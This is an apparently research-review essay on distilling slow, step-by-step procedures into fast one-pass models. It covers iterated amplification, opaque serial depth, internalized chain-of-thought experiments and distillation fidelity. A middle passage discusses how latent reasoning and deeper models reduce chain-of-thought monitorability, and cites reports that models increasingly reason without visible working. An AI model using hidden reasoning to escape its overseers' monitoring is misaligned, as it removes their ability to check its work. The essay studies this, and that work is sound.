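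A model can have a large depth without much capacity for reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers adds about 12,200 steps to the depth. The routine has no learned parameters, and Sheffield and colleagues consider the model's high score a flaw in their measure.

Their rules also directly cover one form of distillation, training a model to carry out several steps of its chain of thought in a single pass. This training adds no depth, so the distilled model has to fit more work into the same layers.

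### Long but shallow, or long with no known shortcut

A slow procedure can take many more sequential steps than it needs. Fully expanded, H's rule for σ⁶³ makes 63 sequential lookups, because each half-power starts from the result of the previous one. Building tables takes far fewer sequential steps. Applying σ twice to every element gives a table for σ², applying σ² twice gives σ⁴, and three more rounds give σ⁸, σ¹⁶ and σ³². Each round handles all 64 elements at once.

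These five doublings are enough for every exponent below 64, since each is a sum of some of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. In the eight-element example, σ¹³ is σ followed by σ⁴ and σ⁸. The first sends 1 to 5 and the other two leave 5 where it is, so σ¹³ sends 1 to 5, which is correct. The lookups for a particular exponent can happen as each table becomes ready, so a computation that would take up to 63 steps one at a time needs only about six rounds.

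Another procedure squares a number, divides by a fixed number N, keeps the remainder, and repeats. With N = 55, starting from 3, the results are 9, 26, 16 and 36. This also applies one function repeatedly, but if N has hundreds of digits, no computer can store a table with an entry for every number below N. Someone who knows the prime factors of N can skip ahead, much as the cycle method does for a permutation. Without the factors, no one knows a way to get the thousandth result much faster than by computing the 999 before it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* reports experiments in which letting models write out their steps greatly improved their accuracy on this task, especially when they had few layers.

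*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem *inherently serial* if it needs a sequence of dependent steps that cannot be efficiently parallelized. Most such problems are only conjectured to be inherently serial, and someone may yet find a way to solve one in few sequential steps.

One of the five tasks from 2018, sequential assignments, comes close. Each variable is f(y, z) for two earlier variables, and f is an arbitrary table, so there is no general way to regroup the steps. With 64 variables, eight of which have given values, the longest possible chain has 56 applications of f. But Christiano and colleagues picked y and z at random from all the earlier variables, which makes most chains far shorter and may help explain why nine layers were enough.

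If a slow procedure is inherently serial and long enough, no one-pass copy of a given size can match its answers, whatever the training data, loss or optimizer. The copy then lacks output fidelity as well as procedural fidelity. A bigger copy could escape this limit. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) notes that a network can simulate a transformer that writes N tokens if the network's depth grows in proportion to N. But such a copy takes about as many sequential steps as the model it replaces, which removes much of the reason for making it.

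He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, looked for this limit in small transformers. In their hardest task, the model receives a sequence of elements from A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and must compute the combined result. Models that wrote down the running result after each element solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128. Models that had to answer in one pass tracked only about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The figures for two and four layers stayed the same as the sequences got longer. Training gave these one-pass models the correct running result at every position, so a lack of feedback does not explain the failure.

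However, trained networks may not learn everything they could represent. For another group in the same study, a one-pass solution exists for sequences of any length, but the models trained without a chain reached only a quarter of full accuracy on the longest ones. The figures of 8, 30 and 110 therefore measure what the networks learned, and the limits on what they could represent may be higher.

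### One layer per round

A defender of iterated amplification can reply that no round requires the model to compress the whole tree at once. Christiano and colleagues wrote that each iteration performs "only a single step of decomposition". Xₙ₊₁ only has to do what Xₙ already does in one pass, plus one more layer of splitting and combining.

The difficulty is that these extra layers accumulate while the network stays the same size. Let dₙ be the number of steps in a row that stand behind Xₙ's answers, and let c be the number H needs to choose subquestions and combine the replies. If the subquestions can run in parallel, then

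dₙ₊₁ = dₙ + c.

If H has to ask k subquestions in sequence, because each depends on the previous answer, then

dₙ₊₁ = k·dₙ + c.

The depth grows steadily in the first case and exponentially in the second. H's rule for permutations has k = 2 and, for odd exponents, c = 1, so the depth starts at 1 for a single lookup and grows to 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. X could handle this because a shallower method exists. Without one, the total depth will eventually be too great for one pass, even if each round adds only a little.

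The A₅ results give a rough idea of how soon this could happen. Suppose H splits a sequence in half, asks X for the result of each half and combines the two. The length X has to handle then doubles every round, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A four-layer network that can track 30 elements would succeed for four rounds and fail in the fifth. An eight-layer network that can track 110 would succeed through the sixth round, at 64 elements, and fail in the seventh, at 128, so doubling the layers adds two rounds. These figures are projected from ordinary training, since nobody has run iterated amplification on the task. In theory, eight layers that each combined neighboring pairs could handle 256 elements, so training may account for part of the shortfall.

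The reply works if the developer enlarges the network over successive rounds, or if the network can keep finding shallower methods. It is also partly right about learning, since Wang, Nichani and colleagues found that easier problems can help a model learn harder ones. But making a solution easier to learn does not add layers to the network. This fits Christiano's own later view that a model's capability limits the size of the tree it can stand in for.

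### Designs that allow more hidden steps

The limit depends on the architecture. Some designs let a model carry out many steps in a row without writing them down. The table gives the opaque serial depths that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived, along with Sheffield and colleagues' figure for looped models. The table is based on the assumption that people cannot read the vectors that pass between steps.

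| Design | How it adds steps | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass through L layers per token | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | Passes a hidden state from each token to the next | O((L + T) log D) |
| Looped transformer | Repeats the whole stack k times per token | k times that of one pass |
| Latent chain of thought | Feeds a vector back in place of a token, for M steps | O(LM(log T + log D)) |
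| Unreadable memory | Stores vectors and reuses them in later queries | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

A model that took 1,000 latent steps would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. It could therefore copy some procedures that a standard transformer of the same size cannot, but its intermediate steps would be as hidden as those inside a single pass. He, Fan and colleagues showed that a model with a fixed number of latent steps still has the same kind of limit, so for an inherently serial task the number of steps has to grow with the length of the problem.

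DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, passing both tokens and vectors from one revision to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) estimates that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the matching standard model if people can't read the vectors, and 1.1 times if they can. The higher estimate assumes 48 revisions, though the model usually makes 12 to 16. The researchers also reduced each vector to the information in its eight most likely tokens without hurting performance on their benchmarks, which favors the lower estimate.

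*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that recent models solve harder problems with no visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models had managed problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

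Greater depth may also have contributed. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could have two or three times the depth of OpenAI's previous models, but they also cite the company's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If the chief scientist's statement is right, depth has changed far less since GPT-4 than what models can do in one pass.

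## When training removes the steps, what does the model learn instead?

In the 2018 experiments, X trained on final answers alone, and nobody examined how it reached them. Another method, *internalization*, gives the model much more help. The model first learns to write out every step of a procedure, and the researchers then delete the steps from the training data until only the answer is left. Because the researchers choose the steps, they know which intermediate results a faithful copy would compute. If gradient descent tends to preserve a slow procedure, these experiments should be the most likely to show it.

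### Deleting the working

The first version copied a model's internal vectors instead of deleting text. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher model to write out its working. A second model, the emulator, learned to predict some of the teacher's internal vectors from the question alone, and a third, the student, learned to turn those vectors into an answer. The researchers then joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on final answers, so the emulator no longer had to match the teacher's vectors.

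This raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer language model, from 2% to 96% on multiplying two five-digit numbers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy rose only from 17% to 22%, compared with 44% for the same model when it wrote out its steps.

The last stage of training had a revealing effect on GSM8K. Before it, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions back into words that looked like the teacher's steps, and the system solved 9.4% of the problems. Afterwards it solved 21.9%, but the translated words no longer made sense. When the researchers kept the emulator fixed and trained only the student, accuracy reached just 13.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the emulator change its predictions. (The new vectors might still have held the old intermediate results in a form that the translation could not read.)

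Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this arrangement with a simpler method that needs only one model. To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learns to write the working, 48 + 360, and then the answer, 408. The researchers then remove the first symbol of the working, train until the model has adjusted, and repeat with the next symbol until the model goes straight from the question to 408. In the main experiments, they removed eight symbols on each pass through the data.

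| Task | Model | Trained without steps | Steps removed gradually | Writes its steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit products | GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5-digit products | GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 9-digit products | GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The written working for a nine-digit product takes 246 tokens, and GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so the model cannot be producing one written token per layer. It answers about 11 times as fast as the version that writes out the working, but it could not absorb all the steps for 11-digit products. Training was also fragile. It failed on seven-digit products when 16 symbols were removed at a time, and in one pair of nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, only one model learned the task.

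All these figures measure accuracy on problems like those in training. They show that a model can learn to answer without writing out its steps, but not whether it still computes those steps internally or how well it does on unfamiliar problems.

### A counter with known steps

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied both questions on tasks simple enough to define exactly. Let h_θ be a model with parameters θ, and let P(h_θ) be a slow system that calls the model many times, for instance to write a chain of thought. A model with new parameters θ′ *internalizes* the slow system if

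h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x) for every input x

and it runs faster than the slow system on every input. The definition doesn't mention intermediate results. It requires perfect output fidelity on all possible inputs, and no procedural fidelity.

Tsilivis and colleagues also give a looser definition, which requires only that the two systems' average errors on a given mix of inputs differ by at most a small amount ε. Two systems can meet this condition and still disagree often. If the slow system is wrong on 5% of inputs and the fast one is wrong on a different 5%, their average errors are equal, but they give different answers on 10% of inputs.

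The main task is to keep a count modulo n. The counter starts at 0, and each input σ is a whole number from 0 to n − 1:

qₜ₊₁ = (qₜ + σₜ₊₁) mod n

Take n = 3 and the inputs 2, 1, 2, 0, 2. The counter passes through the states 2, 0, 2, 2 and 1, so the answer is 1. A model that writes every state needs to know only nine facts, one for each combination of a state and an input. Internalization then removes the states from the left:

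| Stage | States the model writes | Inputs it combines to get the first one | Possible totals of those inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 to 6 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 to 10 |

By the last stage, the model has to compute the final state from five inputs in one pass. It could repeat the five small additions internally, one after another. It could also add the inputs as ordinary numbers to get 7, then take the remainder after dividing by 3, which is 1. Both methods give the correct final state for every sequence.

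The second method is harder to learn in full because it needs the right remainder for each total from 0 to 10, and some totals are rare. Only one of the 243 possible sequences, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, adds up to 10. A network that never learned what to do with a total of 10 will get that sequence wrong. For the same sequence, a model that writes its states will produce 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 using additions that appear constantly in its training.

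### What happened over 15 to 25 steps

In the main experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to track counters and one other device over 15, 20 or 25 steps. They compared three kinds of training:

- *Direct training* showed the model only the inputs and the final state.
- *Chain-of-thought training* showed it every state, and the model wrote every state when tested.
- *Internalization* began with every state and removed the earliest remaining one at each stage.

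They ran each combination with 30 random seeds and counted a run as a success if the model got the final state right more than 95% of the time. They counted successes instead of averaging accuracy because nearly every internalization run ended with accuracy that was either good or at the level of guessing.

Each model had two tests. In the familiar test, every input value was equally likely, as in training, while in the shifted test, larger values were more common. With n = 3, for example, the values 0, 1 and 2 came up 4%, 32% and 64% of the time in the shifted test. The counter's rule was the same in both tests.

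Direct training failed. Chain-of-thought training succeeded on familiar inputs and did almost as well on shifted ones. Internalization often succeeded on familiar inputs, but far from always (about a third of runs succeeded in one comparison with n = 3, 5 and 7), and it succeeded much less often on shifted inputs. For two of the counters, the researchers also measured accuracy throughout training. These models could handle shifted inputs while they wrote out their work, but their accuracy on those inputs fell progressively as the researchers removed more of the written states.

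A rough calculation suggests why. With n = 3 and 25 steps, the inputs in a sequence add up to 25 on average in training and 40 in the shifted test. Only about one training sequence in 8,000 has a total of 40 or more, while more than half of the shifted sequences do. In the last stage, where the model answers with no written states, only about 32 of the 256,000 training sequences have such totals. A network that adds up the inputs and then converts the total into a remainder would have had little chance to learn the conversion for large totals. The researchers similarly suspect that a network struggles to learn the remainder for many inputs at once from evenly mixed sequences.

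The order of deletion matters too. In one comparison, removing states from the beginning of the chain worked in a third of the runs, while removing them from the end failed in every run. Deng and colleagues had seen the same pattern in multiplication and suspected that the later steps, which depend on the earlier ones, are harder to absorb because only a few positions are left in which to compute them. Tsilivis and colleagues point instead to the position where the network has to do the combined calculation. This position stays fixed when states are removed from the beginning but moves at every stage when they are removed from the end.

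Iterated amplification might still work on counters even though direct training failed, because direct training used only full-length sequences, whereas X trained on a mix of easy and hard questions. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained a model on a single mix of examples showing different numbers of states, with a token indicating the answer's length, it learned both to answer directly and to write out the whole chain. It handled shifted inputs better when it wrote out the chain than when it answered directly. The models trained by gradual deletion could not recover this way, so they had lost the slow procedure as well.

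### Where the steps go

Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether a network absorbs 25 written steps by carrying out one in each layer. They compared networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers with roughly the same number of parameters, so the shallower networks were wider. Extra width helped more than extra depth, and the 25-layer networks did poorly, even though only they had enough layers to give each step its own.

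That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because deep, narrow networks may be harder to train. The success of some one-layer networks is stronger evidence. A single layer cannot perform a long chain of additions that each depend on the one before, so these networks must have combined the inputs in parallel.

The models internalized counters less often when n was prime (11 or 13) than when it was 14, 15 or 16, although n made no apparent difference to direct training or to training with written steps. Tsilivis and colleagues propose that a network can split some counters into smaller ones. For n = 15, it can keep one count modulo 3 and another modulo 5, which together determine the count modulo 15. They proved that this takes a width proportional to 3 + 5 = 8, compared with 11 for n = 11. If the networks do this, they are tracking quantities that never appeared in the written steps. But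 this is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why 16 was easier than 13, because 16 is a power of a single prime and can't be split this way. The same construction would need a width proportional to 16.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, had already found more direct evidence that networks rely on totals. They proved that a transformer can track any device of this kind over T inputs with a number of layers proportional to log T. For many such devices, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with T. They call any such shallow solution a shortcut, even if it is correct on every input. More often, *shortcut* means a computation that reaches the right answers by another route on inputs like those in training, and can fail on other inputs. Liu and colleagues found that a shallow solution can become a shortcut in this second sense if the network learns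 it only partly.

Researchers trained transformers to track 19 devices over 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate for every device with a finite number of states. One task was parity, which means working out whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In training, half of the inputs were 1s on average. Accuracy fell as the researchers moved the proportion of 1s in the test sequences away from half. When they sorted the test sequences by their number of 1s, they found that the errors came with counts that were rare in training. For example, fewer than one training sequence in a billion has 80 or more 1s. One would expect these errors from a network that counts the 1s and then converts the count to odd or even.

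These networks had never written any steps, so this kind of failure can occur without deleting steps. It can happen whenever a network has to answer in one pass. When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to write out its states and made it attend mostly to recent tokens, it learned the step-by-step solution and kept perfect accuracy on the same tests.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) describes a different failure, in arithmetic without written steps. According to *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), models often treated operations as if their order didn't matter. This worked when problems followed a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers shuffled the order of the premises. For a counter, order doesn't matter, so using the total is a correct method that the network may have learned incompletely,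 and more examples with rare totals could repair it. Ignoring order in subtraction is a mistake, since 9 − 4 and 4 − 9 are different, and more training on the same template would not expose it.

### When internalization is exact

Two theorems show that removing the steps can produce a perfect or nearly perfect fast model. Both concern a harder version of parity, in which only k of the input bits count and the learner isn't told which ones. Learning this directly from answers is extremely hard for methods based on gradient descent.

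In the version that Tsilivis and colleagues studied, the written steps are running parities: the first secret bit, then the parity of the first two, and so on. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write these steps and then, as training removes them one at a time, learns to give the final parity at once. With high probability over the training data, the result is correct for every possible input. The final network computes

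f(x) = s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d)

where d is the number of bits, the w's are learned weights, and s is a function that gives 0 for an even whole number and 1 for an odd one.

Suppose the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, and the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The running parities of the secret bits are 1, 0 and 1. A network with a weight of 1 on each secret bit and 0 on the others adds up 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is odd, so it outputs 1. It never computes the running parity of the first two secret bits, which is 0. The network has perfect output fidelity even though training has completely replaced the step-by-step calculation.

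The function s makes this possible. The researchers built it into the network, and it works for every whole number, however rare in training. The network only has to learn which bits count. Rounding the weights to whole numbers after each stage removes any small errors that remain, although the researchers' experiments also worked without it. In the counter experiments, by contrast, the network had to learn the remainder function from examples. Tsilivis and colleagues believe this is the main reason those models did badly on shifted inputs, even though the theorem guarantees success on all of them.

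In the other theorem, the network still computes the intermediate steps after it stops writing them out. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, write each bit as 1 or −1, so that the parity is the product of the secret bits. The written steps form a tree. With 16 secret bits, multiplying in pairs gives eight products, then four, then two, then one. Training removes one level of the tree at a time, so k secret bits need only log₂ k stages, or four here. The finished network has log₂ k layers, and each computes one level of the tree from the results of the level below. The error in the final answer is exponentially small once the input is long enough. In an experiment with 30 bits, 16 of them secret, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy, and each layer attended to the two values it needed to multiply.

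The network's design already contained much of the tree. Huang and colleagues replaced each deleted step with a blank, so every intermediate product still had its own position. They also set gates that let each layer write only at the positions for its own level, and hid the values at the same and higher levels. A fixed function performed the multiplication by turning the average of two equal values into 1 and the average of two opposite values, which is 0, into −1. Rounding then kept the finished layers from changing. Gradient descent only had to find which two positions each step should read. The theorem therefore shows that training can fill in a procedure whose layout is already in place, but not that training would choose that layout.

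### A network that kept its partial products

One network did keep many of its intermediate results without gates or a special mask. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used gradual deletion to train a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. It reached 100% accuracy, compared with about 1% for a network of the same size trained directly. The directly trained network got about 81% of the individual digits right, but never learned most of the middle ones, which depend on the most combinations of input digits. A 12-layer network trained directly did no better.

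The researchers then took the successful network apart. Write the two numbers as digits aᵢ and bⱼ, starting from the right with a₀ and b₀. The digit in column k of the product depends on a running sum:

ĉₖ = (the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1

For 12 × 34, the first column sums to 2 × 4 = 8. The second sums to 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which leaves a 0 and carries 1. The third sums to 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the result is 408.

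In the first layer of the trained network, each attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product. The second layer then retrieves the stored products needed for a given column. Bai and colleagues could also estimate ĉₖ much more accurately from the successful network's internal vectors than from the failed network's.

These steps differ somewhat from the ones the network learned to write. In its written working, it multiplied one whole number by each digit of the other, which for 12 × 34 gives 48 and 360. Without the written steps, it stored products of single digits and gathered them by column. Both are forms of long multiplication, so the network kept its procedure only in a loose sense. The researchers drew their conclusions from what the network attended to and how its answers changed with the input digits. They did not alter a stored product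 to see whether the answer changed to match, which would have tested more directly how the network uses it.

A network can learn this method without training on the written steps. Bai and colleagues added a second term to the loss that trained the network to represent ĉₖ internally, and it reached 99% accuracy. It learned a similar way of collecting products, though one of its attention heads also attended to all the necessary digits at once. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single line, and reports that a network with 321 parameters is enough if the digit products form a two-dimensional grid.

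### When steps survive

The counter and the multiplication network started from the same kind of training, but their steps had different uses. A counter needs its intermediate states only if it takes the inputs one at a time. Its answer depends only on the total of the inputs, which a network can compute in parallel. Multiplication has no such summary, because each column needs its own digit products. A shallow network can compute all of these products at once and has room to store them.

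This suggests that gradient descent keeps an intermediate result if the network's easiest way to get the training answers uses it, and otherwise tends to replace it. The evidence comes from a handful of small networks, but another case in the survey by Pan and colleagues fits this pattern. A small transformer trained to find paths through trees worked backward from the goal, climbing one level per layer. Each step depended on the last, and the network kept them in order. When the path was too long for its layers, the network fell back on a rule of thumb based on looking one step ahead.

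A designer can change which way is easiest, as Huang and colleagues did with their gates and Bai and colleagues did with an extra term in the loss. The 2018 experiments used neither method for X. In the transit example, price alone nearly always predicts the planner's choice, so training on those choices does little to make the model work out the flood risk before answering.

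## How closely do distilled language models match the procedures they were trained on?

Large language models can follow a decomposition written in ordinary words, so researchers can distill procedures that resemble the transit planner's much more than halving an exponent does. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' terms for quick and deliberate thinking. In the paper, System 1 means that the model answers directly, and System 2 means that it writes intermediate text first.

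The same model was both teacher and student. It answered a set of questions using a slow method, and the researchers then trained it on only the questions and its final answers, without the intermediate steps. X received the same kind of training in 2018, but this experiment used fixed prompts in place of H and ran only one round.

### A judge that splits its question

Branch-Solve-Merge is the slow method closest to iterated amplification. It picks the better of two answers to a user's request. Suppose someone asks for a packing list for a week's hike, and two chatbots each write one.

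1. *Branch*: the model lists criteria that suit the request, such as completeness and total weight.
2. *Solve*: separate calls to the model score the lists on each criterion.
3. *Merge*: the procedure averages the scores, and the list with the higher average wins.

Models that judge answers tend to favor one position, such as whichever answer comes first. When Llama-2 judged directly, its verdict changed on 56.7% of test pairs after the two answers were swapped. Branch-Solve-Merge reduced this to 30.4%, using about 2,118 tokens per verdict.

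Yu and colleagues used the same test to choose their training data. They ran Branch-Solve-Merge twice on each of 19,672 pairs from OASST2, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and dropped every pair whose winner changed with the order. If the method was as unstable on these pairs as on the test pairs, the filter removed about 6,000 of them.

On 273 new pairs of responses from OASST2, the distilled model agreed with human judges 58.4% of the time, compared with 49.1% for Branch-Solve-Merge, and used 4 tokens instead of 2,118. Swapping the order of the responses changed its verdict on 12.2% of pairs. It also did better than Branch-Solve-Merge on MT-bench, so the improvement extended beyond requests like those in training.

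### What the filter can and cannot remove

Rephrase and Respond, another of the slow methods, has the model restate a question in more detail before answering it. Yu and colleagues tried it on joining the last letters of words, where "Edgar Bob" should give "rb". They ran the method eight times on each training question and kept the majority answer, dropping questions that had no majority. The fast copy trained on these answers got 98.0% of test questions right, compared with 87.5% for a copy trained without the filter and 44.5% for a single run of the slow method.

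Not all of that gain came from the slow method. As a control, the researchers trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered the same way, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 69.5%. More than half of the improvement was therefore available without any rephrasing. (On a second task, tracking whether a coin ends up heads or tails, the same control gave no improvement.)

Voting works when separate runs seldom arrive at the same wrong answer, but it can't correct an error the slow procedure makes every time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Yu and colleagues took the most common answer from ten attempts at each of 7,461 training problems, and only 56.8% of those answers were correct. Likewise, a planner who never thinks about flooding will pick the same transit design whichever of the two is shown first, so the swapped-order filter will keep that verdict.

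Filtering also changes the mix of training questions by removing those that the slow procedure answers inconsistently, which are probably among the hardest. The fast model will still have to answer questions like these, without having trained on any.

### A copy that beats its teacher has not matched it

In work on distillation, the *teacher* is usually the system that supplies the answers, and the *student* is the model that learns from them. A student that gets more answers right than its teacher must answer some questions differently, so its higher accuracy is evidence of lower output fidelity.

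Accuracy alone puts only loose limits on fidelity. Let a_T and a_S be the shares of questions that the teacher and the student get right, and let F be the share on which they give the same answer. Both are right on at least a_T + a_S − 1 of the questions, and there they agree. Exactly one is right on at least |a_T − a_S| of them, and there they disagree. So

a_T + a_S − 1 ≤ F ≤ 1 − |a_T − a_S|

The last column of the table applies this to Yu and colleagues' results. For the two judging tasks, accuracy means agreement with human judges. The trivia questions came with a misleading opinion, and the slow method for them, System 2 Attention, rewrites the question without the opinion before answering it.

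| Task | Direct answer before training | Slow method | Fast copy | Tokens, slow and fast | Possible range of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging, OASST2 | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 and 4 | 7.5–90.7% |
| Judging, MT-bench | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 2,063 and 4 | 36.9–92.1% |
| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 and 26 | 42.5–46.5% |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 and 50 | 52.9–98.5% |
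| Trivia with an opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 and 56 | 57.3–94.7% |
| GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 and 18 | 0–54.4% |

The most accurate copy, the one for the last-letter task, matches a single run of its teacher less than half the time. It may match the eight-run vote it was trained on much more often, but Yu and colleagues did not report that vote's accuracy on the test questions. On the coin-flip task, the copy and its teacher are almost equally accurate, but they could disagree on anywhere from hardly any to nearly half of the questions.

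For the OASST2 judge, the swapped-order results narrow the range a little. A perfectly faithful copy would have kept all of its teacher's position bias, but Branch-Solve-Merge changed its verdict on 30.4% of pairs and the copy on 12.2%. So on at least 18.2% of pairs, the teacher's verdict changed and the copy's did not, which means they disagreed in at least one of the two orders.

Here the departure from the teacher looks like an improvement when checked against people's votes on the same pairs. Those votes served as an outside score, as the result of the game does in Go. Without them, one could not tell whether a copy that disagreed with its teacher on a fifth of the pairs was correcting the teacher's mistakes or adding its own.

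On GSM8K, the distilled model was neither accurate nor faithful to its teacher. It solved 7.13% of the problems, while the teacher, writing out its chain of thought, solved 52.77%. Before distillation, the model had solved 7.58% after seeing eight example answers without working, so the training did not improve its accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to math requiring a very different kind of reasoning. One difference is that a network can consider the independent criteria in Branch-Solve-Merge in parallel, while each step of a math problem tends to depend on the one before. But GSM8K problems take only a few steps, and a far smaller model did much better on them when the steps were removed gradually during training. The poor result therefore probably had more to do with the limits of this training method than with what the network could represent.

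### Measuring agreement directly

Yu and colleagues did not report how often a copy gave its teacher's answer. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* had already proposed a simple way to measure it, called *top-1 agreement*. With n test inputs,

agreement = (1/n) × (the number of inputs on which teacher and student rate the same answer most likely)

Two good models will often agree because both are right, so a high agreement rate doesn't prove that one copied the other. If three unrelated models are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate, the weakest agrees with the best on at most 60% of inputs, and the middle one agrees with the best on at least 70%, though neither learned from it. The paper therefore added a control, a second student trained in the same way by a different teacher. If the control agrees with the original teacher as often as that teacher's own student does, the training has passed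 on nothing specific to that teacher. In the paper's image experiments, the control students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did.

On a simple task, a small network trained to copy another network's classifications of handwritten digits matched it on over 99% of test images. With a larger network and photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even though student and teacher had the same design. When the teacher was a group of five networks, agreement reached 86% with the best of many training variations.

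Some of this shortfall was present on the training images. The student matched a teacher of the same design on only 95% of the images it trained on when these included 50,000 artificial ones, and on about 60% when it trained with heavily altered images. In another experiment, increasing the number of passes through the training data from 300 to 5,000 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%.

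Starting the student close to the teacher's final parameters did work. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student's initial parameters were a blend of 37.5% the teacher's final values and 62.5% random ones, but a blend with 25% of the teacher's values did not help. This remedy is hard to apply to iterated amplification. The next model can start from the current model's parameters, but its target is the current model working with a person, and no known set of parameters reproduces that combination.

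Closer agreement with the teacher made students more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. When a network learned from an identical one, the student at first did better than its teacher, but it lost that advantage as the two agreed more closely. When the teacher was a group of three networks and clearly better than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, with small training sets, students closer to an identical teacher gained more, although agreement again never reached 100%.

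The broadest measurements for language models come from Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. They distilled models of up to 14 billion parameters into smaller ones, and the students wrote out their reasoning on math problems. On simple arithmetic problems, students gave the same final answer as their teachers up to 94.5% of the time. But students that agreed more with their teachers did not perform better. The correlation between agreement and performance was −0.63 on the arithmetic problems and −0.33 on GSM8K, though the GSM8K result could be chance.

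Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning, using a score for how many short runs of words two texts share. On GSM8K, the score's correlation with the students' performance was 0.01. They concluded that distillation can raise accuracy without preserving the teacher's way of reasoning. That is plausible, but because the score compares wording, it can be low for two texts that describe the same calculation and high for two that describe different ones. The written reasoning also may not match what the network computes internally.

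### Self-distillation in 2026

More recent work mostly uses *self-distillation*, in which teacher and student are copies of one model and the teacher sees something extra. In Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, the extra material is the model's own reasoning. The teacher copy first solves a problem x with a long chain of thought z. The student then writes its own response y from the problem alone. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities with those of a teacher that has also read the first k tokens of z:

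L(θ) = the average of Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | x, z₁…z_k, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same. If k covers the whole chain, which is called *full masking*, the student has to write its solution as though it had already done all the reasoning. Because the comparison uses the student's own text, the student gets feedback on situations it actually encounters.

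With Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the fully masked student solved about 92% of GSM8K problems, while the teacher solved 94% using eight times as many tokens. This result is not comparable to the 2024 failure, so it doesn't show a reversal. The student still wrote nearly 300 tokens per problem, far more than a bare answer needs, so it was still showing some of its working. It had also solved 86% of the problems in about 260 tokens each before distillation, which added only about six points.

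Graph coloring is a harder test. The model must give each point of a network one of a few colors so that no two linked points match. The teacher solved 92% of the familiar graphs using about 6,000 tokens, while the fully masked student wrote about 70 tokens and solved 12%. Kalwar and colleagues took this to mean that full internalization isn't feasible for the task. Their own comparison with plain fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions, which is how Yu and colleagues trained their copies, points to a different conclusion:

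| Model | Familiar graphs | Harder graphs, same type | Harder graphs, another type | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
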